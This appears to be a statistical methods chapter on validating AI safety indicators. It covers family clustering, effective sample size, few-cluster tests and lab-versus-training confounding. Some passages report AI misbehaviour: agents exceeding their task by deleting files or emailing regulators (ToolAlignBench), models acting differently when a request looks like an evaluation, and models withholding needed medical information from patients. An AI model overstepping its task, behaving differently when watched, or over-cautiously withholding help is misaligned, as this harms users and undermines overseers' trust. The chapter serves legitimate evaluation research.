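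*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) tested 15 models from six families: five from GPT and two each from Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Each model played 100 characters and, in each role, answered each of 30 questions from a standard questionnaire on moral judgment ten times. A model's moral robustness is high if it gives the same answer to a question each time it plays the same character. The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 33 times higher than the least robust. Family explained 96.3% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness.

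The intraclass correlation (ICC) is about 0.95, slightly below that 96.3%, after correcting for the variance that six family averages fitted to 15 numbers would explain by chance, which is about 36% on average if family made no difference. With an average family size of 2.5, the design effect is 1 + 1.5 × 0.95, or about 2.4, so the 15 models carry about as much information about average robustness as six independent ones.

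Costa and colleagues also measured moral susceptibility, which is how much a model's answers change from one character to another. Family explained 53.9% of the variance, but a permutation test, which repeatedly reassigns the models to families at random, gave a p-value of 0.137, so the result could be due to chance. The corresponding ICC is about 0.3, which gives the same 15 models an effective sample size of about ten. But six families are too few to estimate an ICC well. A conventional 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.84, so the effective sample size could be anywhere between seven and 15.

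An effective sample size therefore belongs to a measurement as well as to a panel, as biologists who compare species have long known. Related species inherit traits from common ancestors, much as related models do. Bartoszek (2018), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, describes a calculation by Ané in which 49 mammal species were worth only six independent ones for estimating the ancestral value of a trait. Ané's formula takes the correlation between every pair of species, arranges these in a matrix, inverts it and adds up all the entries. For families of models with no ties between them, it reduces to

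effective sample size = Σ<sub>g</sub> *n*<sub>g</sub> / (1 + (*n*<sub>g</sub> − 1) × ICC),

where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of models in family *g*. This is the most that the panel can yield, and an analyst gets it only by giving models from large families less weight. A plain average over all models can do much worse. Its design effect uses Σ*n*<sub>g</sub>²/*n* in place of *m*, which is the average size of the family that a randomly chosen model belongs to. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' list that figure is 14.7, mainly because of Alibaba. The next table shows what the 192 models would be worth under three assumed values of the ICC.

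| Assumed ICC | Effective sample size, plain average | Effective sample size, best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 51 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 37 |

At an ICC of 0.95, a plain average over 192 models is about as precise as one over 14 independent models, even though the panel has 36 developers. Adding more models from the same developers would hardly help. When families are equal in size, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of families divided by the ICC. Six families with an ICC of 0.5 therefore give at most the precision of 12 independent models, even if each family has a thousand members.

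For nested groups, such as releases within developers, Bartoszek describes a shortcut by Smith that multiplies the number of groups at each level by that level's share of the variance and adds up the results. For moral robustness this gives 6 × 0.95 + 15 × 0.05, or about 6.5, close to the earlier figure. With enough data, an analyst could add a level for releases. Smith admitted that the method reduces the problem of related cases but doesn't remove it.

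### When indicator and property both cluster

Validation is usually about the relation between an indicator and a safety property, where the loss of information can be smaller. For a correlation between two unrelated measurements, the design effect in families of equal size is approximately

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC<sub>indicator</sub> × ICC<sub>property</sub>.

For the slope of a fitted line, the second ICC is the ICC of the errors around the line. If either ICC is zero, related models are as informative as unrelated ones, but if both are high, the whole panel is only slightly more informative than one model per family.

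Costa and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 between robustness and susceptibility and call the two essentially orthogonal, meaning unrelated. With ICCs of 0.95 and 0.3, the 15 models provide about as much information about this correlation as ten independent models would. In a sample of ten, an observed correlation of −0.03 is compatible with true correlations from roughly −0.65 to 0.6. The study therefore found no sign of a relation, but a fairly strong one could exist.

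In a larger panel, a strong correlation can remain distinguishable from zero even after allowing for similarity among related models. Across 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that those that did better on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, tended to do worse on a benchmark that disguises harmful requests in unusual styles, with a correlation of −0.56. If the 134 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from −0.67 to −0.43. If they provided only as much information as 30 independent models, it would run from −0.77 to −0.25, which still excludes zero. For a correlation of −0.2, the interval would exclude zero with 134 independent models but include it with 30.

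Even when the ICC is low, ignoring the grouping can produce many false positives if the groups are very large. In 2004, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan used more than 500,000 employment records to test the effects of laws they had made up. The ICC was only about 0.03, but tests that ignored the grouping found a significant effect more than 67% of the time, rather than the expected 5%.

Clustering can also produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any family. Linguists call this kind of problem Galton's problem. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) gives the example of a positive correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds. Languages with few speakers and few sounds are concentrated in the Americas, Australia and Oceania. Within each large region the trend is weak, and in some regions it is negative. Similarly, the panel of twelve invented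 models had a pooled rank correlation of 0.78, even though unsafe rates did not differ within any family.

The formula also suggests that the same number of families can provide more information when the indicator varies a lot within them, because the ICC is then low and each sibling contributes more. Several versions of one base model, trained to differ in the behaviour of interest, would therefore add more than several sizes of one release that all behave alike.

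### The smallest possible p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the indicator were unrelated to the property. With few families, the smallest possible p-value can be found by counting.

The sign test uses only whether the indicator points in the right direction in each family. If the indicator were useless, its direction in each family would be like a coin toss, so the chance of it being right in all *G* families is 0.5<sup>*G*</sup>. The rank correlation of family averages is also limited by the number of families. With four families, only two of the 24 possible orders agree or disagree perfectly with a given order, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/24, or 0.083.

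| Families | Sign test, all families right (one-sided) | Sign test, one family wrong (one-sided) | Perfect rank correlation of family averages (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.109 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.035 | below 0.001 |

A sign test on three or four families can't reach significance at the usual 0.05 level. In Srivastava's study of degraded text, the vocabulary measures beat the baseline in all three withheld families, which gives a p-value of 0.125. Five families are enough only if the indicator beats the baseline in all of them. If it fails in one, at least eight families are needed.

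Five families also give a poor chance of detecting an indicator that works in most families. Suppose an indicator points the right way in 80% of all families. The chance that it does so in all five is 33%, so the test would miss it about two times in three. An analyst would need about 20 families for an 80% chance of a significant result. Of the 36 developers in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' list, only 25 have the two models needed to show any direction.

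The sign test assumes independent results, but validation folds overlap in their training data. This is another reason to apply the test to the relation inside each family rather than to the folds.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a medical benchmark, includes a test that had almost no chance of succeeding. The benchmark covers cases in which a cautious answer can leave a patient without information they need. In 22 pairs of scenarios, a patient and a doctor each present the same clinical problem. Graders scored how much important information each answer left out, on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap is the patient's score minus the doctor's, so it is positive when the model left out more for the patient. Gringras predicted that the gap would grow with the intensity of a model's safety training. He ranked six models by this intensity from public information and registered the ranking before collecting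 the main data. The test used only five of them because GPT-5.2 returned many empty answers.

| Model | Rank by safety training | Gap | Rank by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0.38 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 0.31 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0.65 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.10, with a one-sided p-value of 0.475. Gringras notes that significance would have required a correlation above 0.90, though exactly 0.90 would have been enough. Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least that high, for a p-value of 0.042, while the next lower value, 0.80, gives 0.067. He also tested whether the true correlation was close to zero, but the interval, −0.79 to 0.85, was too wide to establish that. The scores also depended on the grader. Claude Opus graded the answers in the table, including its own. When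 Gemini 3 Flash did the grading, the gap for Claude Opus fell to 0.06 and the gap for Llama rose to 0.83.

The same study has much stronger evidence for a simpler claim, that models withhold more from patients than from doctors. All five models do so, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.031 for generalising to models from other developers. Gringras also reports a p-value of 0.003 from a test across the 22 scenario pairs, but that is for generalising to new scenarios with these same five models.

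Changing the unit of analysis can change whether a result is statistically significant. In eight scenario pairs, Gringras compared actions that safety training tends to discourage, such as giving a schedule for reducing a drug's dose, with actions it does not. Asking as a doctor helped more with the discouraged actions. The p-value for this difference is 0.0008 when the units are the 40 combinations of scenario pair and model, but 0.07 when they are the eight scenario pairs.

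### Resampling whole families

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. A cluster bootstrap draws whole families instead of single models. From a panel of *G* families, the analyst draws *G* at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recomputes the result, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Models in the same family are always drawn together, so the interval accounts for their correlation without an estimate of the ICC.

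The bootstrap needs many families to work. With three families, there are only ten distinct resamples, however many thousands the computer draws. Suppose that an indicator reduces the prediction error by 2, 5 and 11 points in three families, an average of 6. The resample that contains the lowest family three times comes up once in 27 draws, or 3.7% of the time. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is always the lowest family's result and, by the same reasoning, its upper limit is always the highest. Here the interval runs from 2 to 11, which seems to show a clear benefit.

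Three independent families all fall on the same side of the true median 25% of the time, so an interval from the lowest to the highest misses the median that often, rather than the 5% expected of a 95% interval. Five families allow 126 bootstrap resamples, but even the full range of five families misses the median 6% of the time, which is still too often, and the bootstrap interval is narrower than the full range.

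Because this interval can't extend beyond the range of results from the families in the panel, it excludes zero whenever all of those results have the same sign. With three families, a useless indicator whose direction is random in each family will point the right way in all three 12.5% of the time and the wrong way in all three another 12.5% of the time.

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, warns against reading too much into such intervals. The study compares ways of using existing records to estimate what a rule for choosing whom to treat would have achieved. One method's relative error was 0.015 higher than another's, and resampling five datasets gave an interval from 0.005 to 0.027. Li says the interval is narrow because the gaps within the datasets are similar, and that five clusters carry little information. One dataset was so small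 and noisy that Li puts the number of informative datasets closer to four. Five model families with similar results would also give a narrow interval, but a sixth could still fall far outside it.

A bootstrap interval also depends on what the analyst resamples. Gringras found that one automated grader scored omissions 0.91 points higher on average than another. Resampling 350 combinations of scenario and model gave an interval from 0.83 to 1.00, and resampling the 60 scenarios gave 0.80 to 1.03. Both are legitimate cluster bootstraps, but neither measures how the difference would change with models from other developers.

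### Methods for few families

Economists often study policies that differ between a few dozen regions, so they have worked on this problem for longer than AI researchers. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) warns that with five to 30 clusters, standard tests can find effects too often, even if they allow for correlation within clusters. Most model panels have 30 families or fewer.

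The simplest correction is to compute one result per family and use the t-distribution, which has wider tails when there are few observations. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. With *G* families, the t-distribution has *G* − 1 degrees of freedom, so the interval extends 2.78 standard errors for five families and 4.30 for three. In the example with improvements of 2, 5 and 11 points, the standard error is 2.6 and the interval runs from −5.4 to 17.4. Unlike the bootstrap interval, it includes negative values, which would mean that the indicator makes predictions worse. The method assumes that family results are roughly normally distributed, and three results are too few to check this.

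Cameron and colleagues' own approach is to bootstrap the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, instead of the estimate itself. The version that researchers now use most widely is the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every family in every resample:

1. Fit the relation on the assumption that the indicator has no effect, and record each model's residual (its actual outcome minus the fitted one).
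2. Toss a coin for each family. On tails, reverse the signs of all the residuals in that family.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values to create an artificial panel, and compute the t-statistic of the indicator.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as large as the real one, ignoring their signs.

All the siblings in a family change sign together, which preserves the correlation between them. But five families allow only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern changes the sign of the statistic but not its size, so there are at most 16 different sizes. The p-value therefore can't meaningfully fall below 1/16, or about 0.063, which is also the limit of a two-sided sign test.

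The wild cluster bootstrap with coin tosses can also fail when families are very unequal. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves this for cluster totals with very heavy tails, meaning that a few clusters can dominate the sum however many there are. Adding more clusters then doesn't bring the method closer to the right answer. A list of 36 developers is too short to show whether model panels have such heavy tails, but one developer has 36 models while eleven have one each, which is reason enough to repeat the analysis without the largest family.

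A hierarchical model, like the one Cai and colleagues fitted to 170 families, estimates how much families vary in the wider population. Three families provide very little information about that variation, so the result depends on the prior, which is the analyst's assumption before seeing the data. For simplicity, this example treats the earlier improvements of 2, 5 and 11 points as free of measurement error. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 2 points between families, the 95% interval for the average improvement runs from 3.7 to 8.3 points. If the assumed standard deviation is 10 points, the interval runs from −5.3 to 17.3.

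That is a strong reason to publish the prior and to show the result under several others. Jäger's analysis of languages is a good model for publishing priors, since Jäger writes out the one used for every quantity, including a flat prior for the correlation of interest. Priors can also incorporate existing knowledge. An analyst who has seen how much refusal benchmark scores vary between 30 developers could use that variation to set the prior for a new indicator tested on five developers, as long as the two measurements are similar enough.

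All these methods assume that the analyst knows which models belong together and that the families are independent. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to these methods for economists, makes the same two assumptions. Distillation between laboratories can violate the independence assumption. If two of five families learned from the same teacher model and always give the same result, the panel has four independent results, and the smallest possible one-sided sign-test p-value rises from 0.031 to 0.063.

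## Confounding between laboratory and training method

Even when the families in a panel are independent, an analyst may be unable to tell why one is safer than another. Each laboratory tends to train its models in its own way, so laboratory and training method are confounded, and the data can't separate their effects. This matters because an indicator that responds only to traces of one training method will fail on models from a laboratory that produces the same behaviour by another method.

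### One gap, two causes

Suppose laboratory A trains all its models with method 1 and they behave unsafely 30% of the time, while laboratory B uses only method 2 and its models behave unsafely 10% of the time. The gap is

20 points = laboratory effect + method effect.

Method 2 might account for all 20 points of B's advantage, or for 10, with the rest due to B's other practices. It might even make models 5 points worse, with B's other practices adding 25. These explanations all fit the data exactly. Testing another hundred models from A and B would measure the 20-point difference more precisely but wouldn't show how to divide it. In a regression, the column for laboratory is identical to the column for method, so the software has to drop one and attributes the whole difference to the other.

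Separating the effect of the method from that of the laboratory requires a model that breaks the pattern, such as one that A trains with method 2. If that model's unsafe rate is 25%, method 2 lowers the rate at A by 5 points, from 30%. The other 15 points of the gap are the difference between the laboratories when both use method 2. But the method may have a different effect at B. If a B model trained with method 1 had a rate of 28%, switching to method 2 would lower the rate there by 18 points, to 10%. Statisticians call this difference in effect an interaction, and when there is one, no single number describes the effect of the method.

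Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *ToolAlignBench*, report a gap of this kind. They had AI agents summarise and log company documents, half of which suggested wrongdoing, and counted the runs in which an agent went beyond this job, for example by deleting a file or emailing a regulator. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so in 0.3% of runs and Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-lite in 27.5%. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that the GPT-5 models' low rates come from a reward that multiplies an answer's helpfulness by its safety, and from training to put the deployer's instructions above those of other parties. That is plausible, but the comparison with Google's model can't separate the effects of these features from those of everything else OpenAI does differently. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, had a rate of 7.7%. Comparing it with GPT-5-mini holds the developer constant, but much besides the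 reward changed between the two.

### What developers disclose about their methods

To separate the effect of the laboratory from that of the training method, an analyst has to know which method each laboratory used, but the largest developers describe theirs only in outline. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training has three short paragraphs, one of which is about interpreting older models' scores. In that section, OpenAI says that its models learn to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and that reasoning helps them follow its policies. Other sections mention adversarial training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and safety training for users under 18. The training section doesn't give the amount of data, the reward formula or the order of the training stages.

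Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a similar section. Anthropic trained the model on a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. It then used post-training to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, which describes the values Claude should have, but the section doesn't explain how that post-training works. In its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes. The ticked box, "more than 10 trillion tokens", has no upper limit, and the box below it covers a ten-thousandfold range.

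These accounts describe different tools and targets, which suggests that the training methods differ. But the two companies may share many steps that neither describes, so the accounts don't show how much the methods differ. For closed models, a "training method" column in the analyst's data therefore often adds no information beyond the laboratory's name.

### A correlation that reverses within each laboratory

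Confounding can give an indicator the wrong sign. Suppose that two laboratories have three models each, and that higher is better on both scales.

| Laboratory | Model | Indicator | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Within each laboratory, the correlation between indicator and safety is −1, so a model with a higher reading is always less safe. Across all six models the correlation is +0.81, because laboratory B's models have higher readings and are safer than laboratory A's.

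The pooled result mixes two relations. The between-family relation connects the family averages, which are (2, 2) for A and (7, 7) for B, so its slope is +1. The within-family relation connects each model's deviation from its family's indicator average to its deviation from the safety average, and its slope is −1. The slope of a line through all six points is a weighted average of the two:

pooled slope = *w* × between-family slope + (1 − *w*) × within-family slope,

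where *w* is the share of the indicator's variation that lies between families. Here *w* is 0.90, so the pooled slope is 0.90 − 0.10, or about 0.81 before rounding. It equals the correlation only because indicator and safety happen to have the same spread. Since *w* is so large, the pooled figure is almost entirely a comparison of two laboratories.

The indicator would help a customer choose between a model from A and a model from B, but a developer at B who used it to choose between any two of its own candidates would pick the less safe one. The table is of very little use for a third laboratory, because the positive relation is based on only two family averages, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

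### What a fixed effect removes

A fixed effect gives each family its own baseline. For a straight line, this is equivalent to subtracting each family's average reading and average safety score from its models' values, then fitting one line to the differences. In the six-model example, that line has the within-family slope of −1.

This removes the influence of anything that affects all of a family's models equally, whether or not the analyst knows about it. Examples are a company-wide refusal policy and a grader that is equally harsh on all of a company's models. If every model in a family had the same training method, this also removes the method's overall effect, so that effect can't distort the slope.

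A laboratory fixed effect also removes real signal. If laboratory B's readings are higher because B trains its models more thoroughly to avoid harm, and the models really are safer as a result, an auditor would want the indicator to detect that difference. The fixed effect removes it. An indicator that ranks laboratories correctly but can't rank the models within one can therefore give a null result when fixed effects are included.

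Measurement noise shrinks an indicator's estimated slope more when family fixed effects remove the differences between family averages. Suppose an indicator's true values have a standard deviation of 5 between families and 1 within them, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true slope is the same between and within families, noise reduces the pooled slope by about 4% on average but halves the within-family slope. Noise alone can therefore cause part of a drop in the slope after adding fixed effects.

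An analyst can avoid choosing by fitting both relations at once:

safety = *a* + *b*<sub>between</sub> × (family's average reading) + *b*<sub>within</sub> × (model's reading − family's average reading).

In the six-model example, the two slopes are +1 and −1, and publishing both would show the reversal. The between-family slope is estimated from only one point per family. Differences between laboratories do not affect the within-family slope, but models from one laboratory still differ in size, date and sometimes training, and these differences can confound it.

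### A relation that exists only between models

Fixed effects change the conclusion in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026). Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models to produce something with a particular property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. A model's self-consistency is how often it agreed with itself, adjusted for chance. The outcome was how often the model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had validated as real errors. Each of the 440 observations pairs one model with one medical concept.

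More self-consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient was 1.116 on the log-odds scale, so a perfectly consistent model would have roughly three times the odds of a mistake as a model with chance-level consistency. When they added a fixed effect for each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). A model's consistency on a particular concept barely predicted where that model would make mistakes, although the 95% interval, from about −0.5 to 0.8, does not rule out a moderate relation.

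Mancoridis and Hitzig conclude that self-consistency is a trait of the whole model, useful for comparing models but not for finding one model's weak spots. This fits their results, but they compared ten models from five developers, and four of the models came from OpenAI. Allowing for correlation within each model as well as within each concept raised the standard error from 0.224 to 0.533 and the p-value from below one in a million to 0.036. That calculation still treats OpenAI's four models as independent of one another.

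A tendency to answer yes could also explain the relation between consistency and mistakes across models. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from consistency. If one developer's post-training makes its models more agreeable, it might raise their consistency scores and also make them more likely to accept a flawed medical premise. Consistency would then predict mistakes only while developers kept training agreeableness in the same way.

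### Why withholding families does not remove confounding

Leave-one-family-out validation exposes the problem in the six-model example. With single models withheld, a straight line misses by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.0 for a baseline that ignores the indicator. With a whole laboratory withheld, the line misses by 10 points and the baseline by only 5. It is tempting to go further and argue as follows:

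1. When laboratory C is withheld, the rule has learned nothing from C's models.
2. So if it predicts them correctly, it can't be relying on something peculiar to one laboratory.
3. So a success shows that the indicator tracks safety itself.
4. And a failure shows that it was tracking the laboratory.

The first step holds unless one of the other laboratories is linked to C, for example by distillation. The second step follows from the first and is the main benefit of the design, because a shortcut that works only for A's models won't help with C's.

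The third step doesn't follow, because all the laboratories may share a confounder. Suppose each of three laboratories has an older model, which writes 10 lines of reasoning before it answers and behaves unsafely 40% of the time, and a newer one, which writes 20 lines and behaves unsafely 20% of the time. A rule based on reasoning length would perfectly predict the unsafe rates of each withheld laboratory's models. But if all three laboratories introduced better safety training at the same time as longer reasoning, the length may have no effect on safety. In that case, if a fourth laboratory lengthened its older model's reasoning from 10 to 20 lines without changing the safety training, the rule would predict a rate of 20% when the true rate was still 40%. Adding more laboratories that had made both changes together would make the statistical evidence look stronger but wouldn't improve the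 indicator.

The fourth step fails because withholding a laboratory also withholds anything unique to its models. If C is the only laboratory that uses a certain training method, the fold also withholds that method. The same would be true of a measurement method that an analyst used only on C's models.

| Possible source of the failure | Example | Comparison that would help isolate it |
|---|---|---|
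| The laboratory | C's pretraining data contain less harmful text | Apply A's training method to C's base model |
| The training method | C rewards safe answers where A and B reward refusals | Apply C's training method to A's base model |
| The measuring conditions | A different grader scored C's models | Measure every model again under the same conditions |

In a panel compiled from developers' own reports, differences between laboratories can easily be confounded with differences in how they measure. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its policies, graders and test sets change. An apparent laboratory effect in such a panel may largely be a difference between graders.

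With internal indicators, the prompt used to take the reading can also affect families differently. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a common way to measure whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers average the model's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average over prompts that suggest ordinary use, and score how well the difference sorts new prompts into the two kinds. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, which gives 36 pairs. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on which of three ordinary-use prompts was paired with the same announcement.

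Noël also compared seven models from three families, but made this analysis secondary because family was confounded with prompt format. Gemma 2, the only Google model in the comparison, has no place for a system message (the instruction that normally precedes a conversation), so Noël put the framing text in the user's message. Family alone explained essentially none of the variation in scores, but the combination of family and prompt pair explained 9.3%, meaning that some prompt pairs favoured one family and some another. A study that used a single prompt pair could therefore report a difference between laboratories that another pair would reverse. Withholding families wouldn't reveal this problem, because every fold would use the same prompts.

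### Four recipes on one base model

Some studies hold one of the entangled factors fixed. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They are Meta's own Instruct version, DeepSeek's distillation of R1, and two versions of Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training methods. Zhang and colleagues had one model reply to a forum post and a second model reply to the first, and recorded how often the second reply contained a hedging phrase such as "perhaps" or "it seems".

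| First reply by | Second reply by Meta Instruct | By Tülu 3 (DPO) | By Tülu 3 (RLVR) | By R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 40% | 28% | 29% | 20% |
| Tülu 3 (DPO) | 34% | 21% | 21% | 16% |
| Tülu 3 (RLVR) | 35% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| R1 distillation | 40% | 20% | 22% | 34% |

DPO and RLVR are successive stages of Tülu training. DPO teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers, and RLVR rewards it for answers that a program verifies as correct.

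When replying to Meta's model, the four models had hedging rates between 20% and 40%. They share their base weights, so the difference must come from their later training. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the comparison in the last column, where the R1 distillation hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself but in only 16% of its replies to a Tülu model. This gap of 18.22 points is larger than any hedging gap they found among four instruction-tuned models from different families.

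That result depends heavily on the one distilled model. Zhang and colleagues used all the phrases they tracked to measure how differently the models in a three-model panel converse. A panel of Meta Instruct, a Tülu model and the R1 distillation was 7.5 times as diverse as a panel of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. When they replaced the R1 distillation with the second Tülu model, the panel was only about a sixth as diverse as the three-family panel. Post-training can therefore matter more than family, but it doesn't always. Hedging is also a matter of style, not a safety property. On the Llama models, the phrase list agreed only fairly well with a language model that judged the same replies (a Cohen's κ of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

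The study separates post-training from base weights but not from the organisation that carried it out. The four recipes come from three organisations. The only two from the same organisation are the Tülu versions, and models trained with them hedged at almost the same rates.

### A base model and its instruction-tuned version

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presented each of 20 requests as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a standalone request. One pair of models it tested, OLMo-3-7B and the Instruct version made from it, came from a single developer, the Allen Institute for AI.

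The base model's refusal rate was 10.7 percentage points lower when the request looked like an evaluation than when it seemed to come from a live user. The Instruct version's was 4.3 points higher, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.141). The evaluation framing also raised harmful compliance by 5.7 points in the base model and lowered it by 3.6 in the Instruct version, and a test of whether post-training had changed this effect gave p = 0.025. Both models have the same developer and starting weights, so the reversal suggests an effect of post-training. However, the base model wrote 433 tokens on average and the Instruct version 31, which complicates the comparison because the automated judge was classifying very different kinds of text.

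The other instruction-tuned models in the study, from Mistral AI, Microsoft and Meta, behaved like the OLMo base model and refused 7 to 20 points less often under the evaluation framing. Burnat and Davidson think OLMo's post-training data may explain why its Instruct version differs, but they haven't examined those data. They also can't rule out differences in the intensity of safety training, the base models or the prompt format. Only OLMo had a matched pair, so they couldn't make the same comparison for the other families. When a different safety classifier scored the same responses, the effect for OLMo-3-Instruct stayed in the same direction, but most of its differences from the other families were no longer statistically significant.

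### Removing safety training from four models

Keluskar and colleagues ran the comparison in the opposite direction. They tested four safety-trained models alongside public versions that other people had modified to remove the tendency to refuse. The table shows how often each version contacted someone outside the company in the scenarios that suggested wrongdoing.

| Model (original developer) | Original | Edited version | Relative change |
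|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 43.4% | 6.9% | −84% |
| Mistral-Small-24B (Mistral AI) | 27.5% | 0.3% | −99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 17.5% | 18.4% | +5% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B (Alibaba) | 7.2% | 5.0% | −31% |

Each rate comes from 320 runs, so the change is about three runs for Llama and about seven for Qwen, and neither is clear evidence of an effect. The drops for Gemma and Mistral are far too large to be noise. For those two models, the training to refuse harmful requests was probably also connected to their tendency to report wrongdoing.

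Keluskar and colleagues describe the comparison as isolating the contribution of safety training, but the edited versions come from different makers, and the edits may have changed other behaviour too. Two of the four come from the same project, and their results were −99% and +5%, so differences between makers don't explain the pattern by themselves. The effect of an edit probably also depends on how the original developer trained the model. An indicator that treated "safety training removed" as one condition with one effect would be wrong for at least some of these models. The effect also depends on which outcome is measured. The rate of all out-of-scope actions fell in Gemma and Mistral but rose by 40% in Llama and 22% in Qwen.

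### Three remedies and their costs

All the remedies create or find models in which laboratory and method don't vary together.

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | What can still differ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs within one laboratory | Developer and, ideally, base weights | Everything in the training stage that separates the pair | Access to unreleased versions |
| One recipe on several base models | Post-training data, procedure and the people who run it | Pretraining, network design and prompt format | Computing power and open weights |
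| Open training runs | Whatever the analyst chooses, one step at a time | Little, if the analyst changes one step | Few developers publish them |

Pairs of models from the same laboratory take the fewest resources if they already exist. Closed developers have such pairs. Anthropic, for example, makes a "helpful-only" version of its models and lets some outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Other researchers can't build a panel from these unless several developers agree to give them access. Successive public releases are a poor substitute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, but it mentions improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't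 tell which of them mattered. Even a pair that differs only in training method measures the effect of training at only one laboratory, and the ToolAlignBench results suggest that the effect at another may be quite different.

Applying one recipe to several base models addresses that weakness. If the same team trains Llama, Qwen and Gemma base models on the same data with the same procedure, differences between the results can't come from the post-training recipe alone. Applying a second recipe to the same bases gives the analyst a full grid for estimating the effects of recipe and base model and the interaction between them. The grid also provides the models for a recipe hold-out. However, because this design replaces the original laboratories' post-training, it can't show what Meta's or Alibaba's own safety training does. A recipe tuned for one base may also work badly on another for reasons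 unrelated to safety.

Open training runs, such as those for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, let an analyst compare a model before and after each training stage, and sometimes retrain it with one part of the training method changed. Of the three remedies, only this one can show which part of the method matters. But the open models in these studies have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and an indicator that works on them may not work on a much larger commercial model.

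The measurements cost little compared with training. Zhang and colleagues generated 940,000 exchanges in about 32 hours on one graphics processor, because other organisations had already paid to train the models. It therefore makes sense for an analyst with a small budget to look first for existing models that share a base or a developer, and to pay for new training only where no pair in the panel separates the effect of the laboratory from that of the training method.

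## What happens to published correlations when developers are removed

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. It combines the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, the weighted average that captures the most variation between the models (about 71%). It then reports the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. If the correlation is high, a developer can raise its safety score just by training a larger model and then present the increase as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

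| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withstands prompts meant to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
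| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general capability and recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

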